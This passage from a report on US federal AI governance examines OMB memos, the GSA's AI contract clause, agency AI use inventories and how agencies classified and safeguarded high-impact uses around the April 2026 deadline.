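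The memo is advice, and M-25-21 overrides it if the two conflict. Agencies must still document each decision for the CAIO and protect veterans' preference and access for disabled applicants. Kupor also provides sample wording for these decisions and for waivers.

OPM justifies the memo by arguing that agencies had been too cautious. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* gives the average time to hire as 87 days, against a target of 80. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how the memo treats applicant evaluations. He said in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without counting as high-impact, in which case the agency need not apply the minimum practices.

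Kupor's conditions address part of this objection, but they are hard to enforce. AI saves the most time when officials don't read the whole file, which is when the use should count as high-impact. A CAIO may not be able to tell from the paperwork whether the official made an independent judgment.

### Chat tools in VA hospitals

VA lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information, but it did not classify either as high-impact. Its leaders compared them to search engines. Yet VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that 79 of the 135 prompts in a staff prompt-sharing application were clinical, most often for drafting notes or summarizing care. VA did classify Ambient AI Scribe, a dedicated tool for writing clinical notes, as high-impact.

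The inspectors recommended that VA consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and VA agreed. The inspectors also found no way to identify AI-written notes, which makes it hard to investigate errors.

Agencies disagreed about classification under the old rules too. For 2024, VA classified 145 of its 227 uses as safety- or rights-impacting, while the Department of Health and Human Services classified only four of its 271 that way, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). VA's many medical devices explain some of the gap.

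### Buying AI

The CAIO advises the agency head and the chief financial officer on AI investments, but M-25-21 does not make the CAIO responsible for approving purchases. Contracting officers sign the contracts. The CAIO influences purchases mostly through the minimum practices. If a vendor refuses to share its code, model or data, the agency must find another way to test the product, such as querying it directly or sending the vendor test data to run. If that fails, the agency needs a waiver to use the product for a high-impact purpose.

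Separate OMB memos govern AI contracts. Young issued the first, M-24-18, in September 2024. It required procurement, technology, privacy and civil rights officials to work together on AI purchases, and contracts for rights- or safety-impacting AI had to support the minimum practices. In April 2025 Vought replaced it with M-25-22, which keeps the team approach and applies to solicitations issued from about the start of October 2025. Under the new memo, an agency that expects a high-impact use should tell bidders, so that the contract gives the agency the access it needs for testing and monitoring.

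M-25-22 requires contract terms that stop vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. M-25-21 advises agencies to keep the rights to improvements to their data, such as cleaning and labeling. Both memos address vendor lock-in, where an agency depends so heavily on one supplier that switching becomes too expensive. The remedies in M-25-22 include portable data and models, knowledge transfer to the agency and clear pricing.

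Vought also tells agencies to buy American AI as far as the law allows. M-25-21 does not define an American product or set a minimum domestic share, so it is unclear whether a US company's service built on a Chinese model would qualify. Vought left out some of Young's purchasing advice, including advice on the accuracy of biometric systems, adversarial testing of generative AI and the energy use of large models.

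### "Unbiased" models

Trump added a condition on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Any large language model an agency buys must follow two "unbiased AI principles". "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not skewing answers toward political positions, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a position.

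In memo M-26-04 of December 2025, OMB tells agencies to write these principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documentation, including an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report problems. The principles apply to any large language model an agency buys, even one for routine office work, while the minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

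The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, issued its own AI clause in the autumn of 2026 after two rounds of public comment. Because the clause was a "deviation" from existing procurement regulations, contracting officers could use it immediately in new contracts. It became mandatory on 19 October, while formal rulemaking continued.

GSA removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change and considers the requirement unworkable both technically and contractually. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, which closely follows the order's truth-seeking principle. They must still supply documentation and testing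 methods related to the principles on request, and the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Anex-Ries thought an official could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, though the clause left less room for this than earlier drafts did.

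Tillipman also welcomed a clearer definition of the government data that contractors must protect. The definition resembles a test she had proposed in July, which covers information that reveals how the government operates even if no single record does. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but warned that parts of the clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw an earlier draft.

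## What do the agencies' inventories and plans show?

For 2025, federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and classified 445 of them as high-impact. The total was 69 percent higher than the year before, though part of the increase came from changes in what agencies report. No government-wide count exists of how many high-impact uses met the minimum practices by the 3 April 2026 deadline. VA fully documented its safeguards, while at least five other departments published no update.

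### Where the inventories come from

President Trump created the inventories in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, which required agencies to list their non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI every year. Two years later, Congress wrote the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act. The requirement outlasted Biden's Executive Order 14110 because both the 2020 order and the act predate it. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) cited Biden's order as part of its legal basis, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) cited Trump's 2020 order instead.

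According to GAO, the statutory inventory requirement runs for five years from February 2023. Unless Congress extends it, the inventories will then depend on an executive order and an OMB memo, which a president or an OMB Director can withdraw.

### How an agency makes an entry

The CAIO maintains the inventory, following OMB's instructions. OMB reviews what agencies submit and combines the published lists into one file on GitHub, a code-sharing site. For 2025, agencies had to submit their inventories to OMB by 22 December and publish them by 28 January 2026. FedScoop reported that the original deadlines were 4 November and 2 December, but a 43-day government shutdown delayed the process.

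Each inventory entry describes one use of AI in up to 23 general fields, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, the vendor, the training data, and whether the system uses personal information or demographic variables. Entries for deployed high-impact uses have nine more fields on the minimum practices. Agencies must also list uses still in development and, for one year, those they have retired.

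An agency can report everyday office uses of AI once for the whole organization, unless a particular use is high-impact. OMB lists 20 such common purposes, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and generating code. Some small agencies have nothing else to report. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only commercial products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot for sorting email and writing first drafts.

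The inventories exclude the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies can also withhold entries or details that are exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law, but not simply to avoid embarrassment or because the public does not interact with the system. Brookings says the inventories also do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative.

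### The government-wide totals

The latest government-wide figures are for 2025, which OMB released in April 2026.

| Inventory | Agencies | Uses of AI | Rights- or safety-impacting (2024) or high-impact (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 710 | Categories not yet in force |
| 2024, first release | 37 | 1,757 | 227 (13%) |
| 2024, updated January 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 (16%) |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 (12%) |

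Several agencies reported late, so there are two totals for 2024. FedScoop (2024) gave the first, and OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives the second, which is more complete. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculated growth of 105 percent from the first total, and Brookings calculated 69 percent from the second.

Other counts conflict too. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* (2024) gives 757 uses for 2023. GovExec counts 56 submitting agencies for 2025, while Brookings' analysis counts 41, perhaps because GovExec includes agencies that reported only commercial products.

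Changes in what agencies report also distort the growth rate. NASA's reported AI uses rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency's use had changed little, but it had begun listing research and development uses it previously left out. Without NASA, the government-wide total grew by about 51 percent.

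The total is also a poor measure of how much AI is in operation. Nearly 60 percent of the 2025 uses whose stage is known were pilots or still in development, according to Brookings, and agencies had retired about 9 percent of all the uses they listed. Thirteen large agencies accounted for 76 percent of the total, while the 11 small agencies that took part listed only 60 uses combined.

Science was the most common purpose of agencies' AI uses in 2025, largely because of NASA. Administration, IT, law enforcement and health came next. At the Justice Department, 170 uses, just over half of its total, support law enforcement. Some tools directly carry out the Trump administration's policies. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), uses two to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders on diversity, equity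 and inclusion.

Generative AI is harder to track. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) examined 11 agencies whose total AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Their generative AI uses grew about ninefold over the same period, from 32. The 2025 entries aren't reliably comparable with those figures, because agencies can now report drafting, summarizing and coding tools collectively. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

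### Why the high-impact share fell

High-impact uses made up 12 percent of the 2025 inventory, while rights- or safety-impacting uses made up 16 percent in 2024. Some of the drop is due to NASA, which added hundreds of research uses and has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14 percent.

The new definition may explain some of the rest. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of those that had been labeled rights- or safety-impacting, 175 were later labeled high-impact and 32 were not. The 32 included nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, including tools that help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Eight uses that had not been labeled rights- or safety-impacting were later labeled high-impact, including some in medical diagnosis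 and billing.

Most of the old classifications therefore remained, but some sensitive uses lost their mandatory safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

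### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies' compliance with Biden's rules looked fairly high. *AI in Action*, an official summary of the 2024 inventory, reported that by 16 December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. But these figures predate OMB's updated inventory, which added 124 such uses.

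The 2025 data look much worse. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. A blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, and Brookings was probably using data from before the deadline, because VA later filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. If those entries had already been complete, they could have been at most 15 percent of the total, so there would have been at least 600 deployed high-impact uses. Agencies reported only 445 at any stage.

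In April, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, is the best evidence available, though it relies on agencies' own statements and inventories.

VA and the Department of Labor said they had complied. VA also retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development, which exempted them from the requirements. Labor had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records, and said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply.

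Other agencies' inventories showed gaps. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review and the monitoring plan as unfinished. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot and gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

Some agencies removed the high-impact label instead. The EPA decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same for its only deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The original labels may have been overcautious, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the agencies were correcting them or avoiding the deadline.

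Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and Homeland Security had neither published updated inventories nor answered the reporters. Homeland Security was operating under a partial shutdown that had lasted more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings said that was no excuse, because agencies had known the deadline was coming. The department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database.

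Few agencies mentioned waivers. The Department of Energy reported one for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The CAIO waived the independent review, but the inventory classifies the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed no waiver. OMB requires agencies to count waivers even for uses they keep secret, but there is no government-wide total.

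### How accurate are the inventories?

GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) is the broadest audit of the inventories. It covers the fiscal 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as a missing stage of development.

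GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. Ten agencies agreed, and the rest agreed in part, took no position or disagreed with at least one recommendation. Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO still found gaps. By July 2025, agencies had carried out only four of the 35.

Smaller agencies may have done worse. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found that nearly half of federal agencies had not published a required inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning.

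Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. FedScoop noted that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis software, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. Some agencies don't give each use a permanent ID, so outsiders can't always tell whether a system has disappeared or been renamed.

The Small Business Administration's (SBA) first inventory had both an omission and a disputed classification. The agency published it in March 2026, two months late, and listed no high-impact uses. In September, the agency's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the data analysis company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot.

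The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency still accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

### What the plans must contain

GAO listed 94 government-wide AI requirements, including those for the inventory and the plans, but did not test whether agencies met them. Of the 94, 51 apply to agencies in general, 15 to OMB and 28 to bodies with special roles, such as the Department of Commerce.

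Agencies had to publish two documents by 30 September 2025. One was a compliance plan, which must include steps to update the agency's internal AI rules. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires this plan from every agency, with updates until 2036, unless the agency declares that it does not use AI and does not expect to.

Only CFO Act agencies need an AI strategy. M-25-21 requires it to list the agency's most important current and planned uses, assess how ready the agency is to use AI, and explain how it will improve. The plans for improvement must cover:

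- computing infrastructure;
- data quality and access;
- the agency's capacity for innovation;
- support for research and development;
- risk management;
- recruitment and training;
- investment and procurement.

By 29 December 2025, every agency also needed a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI and had to update its rules on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy. GAO (2026) found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

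### How the plans differ

M-25-21 leaves agencies to design their own procedures for identifying high-impact uses and handling waivers. Langevin compared four compliance plans, from GSA, Homeland Security, Labor and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC.

| Agency | Review of possible high-impact uses | Waivers |
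|---|---|---|
| GSA | A dedicated AI safety team | Requests go to the CAIO and a board of senior officials |
| Homeland Security | Its own framework for identifying high-risk systems | CAIO consults relevant officials, using a written risk assessment |
| Labor | An assessment form that assigns a risk category | None expected; no separate procedure |
| Court Services | A governance body still developing its procedure | None expected; policy still in development |

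The National Archives sets a further limit, allowing its CAIO to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

Langevin worries that safeguards will depend on an agency's resources rather than on the risks its systems pose. The example of the Court Services agency supports that concern, since its work affects people's liberty but its procedures were unfinished. Langevin also argues that M-25-21 makes waivers easier to get. That argument is less convincing, because Vought retained the waiver test used in Biden's memo.

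Agencies with detailed plans have not always reported well. GSA has a team to review high-impact uses, yet the inventory it published in 2026 does not classify uses by risk. Langevin considers Homeland Security one of the better-prepared agencies, but it was among the agencies that had not published an update by the April deadline.

### Late and revised plans

Nearly a year after the deadline, SBA still had no final AI strategy or generative AI policy and had not convened its AI Governance Board. Its managers told the inspector general that they had focused on improving IT infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability, which would prepare the agency for more advanced tools.

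The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is rewriting its AI strategy and, as of September, expected to publish the new version within months, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (2026). Caroline Carusone, who took over as CAIO from the Chief Information Officer in June 2026, wants to judge AI by results such as less paperwork for inspectors, rather than by the number of tools. The agency is also combining its boards for AI governance, data governance and investment review. Its latest inventory has only four entries, including Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI.

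### The Council's part

As with the 2024 template, no public document shows that the Council helped draft the templates for these plans, or that it reviewed any agency's plan or inventory. In its 2025 reporting instructions, OMB says it will work with agencies on their submissions but does not mention the Council. The Advancing American AI Act requires OMB to consult the councils of Chief Information Officers and Chief Data Officers about the inventories. The Chief AI Officers Council did not exist when Congress passed the Act, though OMB can also consult other bodies. GAO does not include the Council among the ten groups it identifies as overseeing or advising on federal AI.
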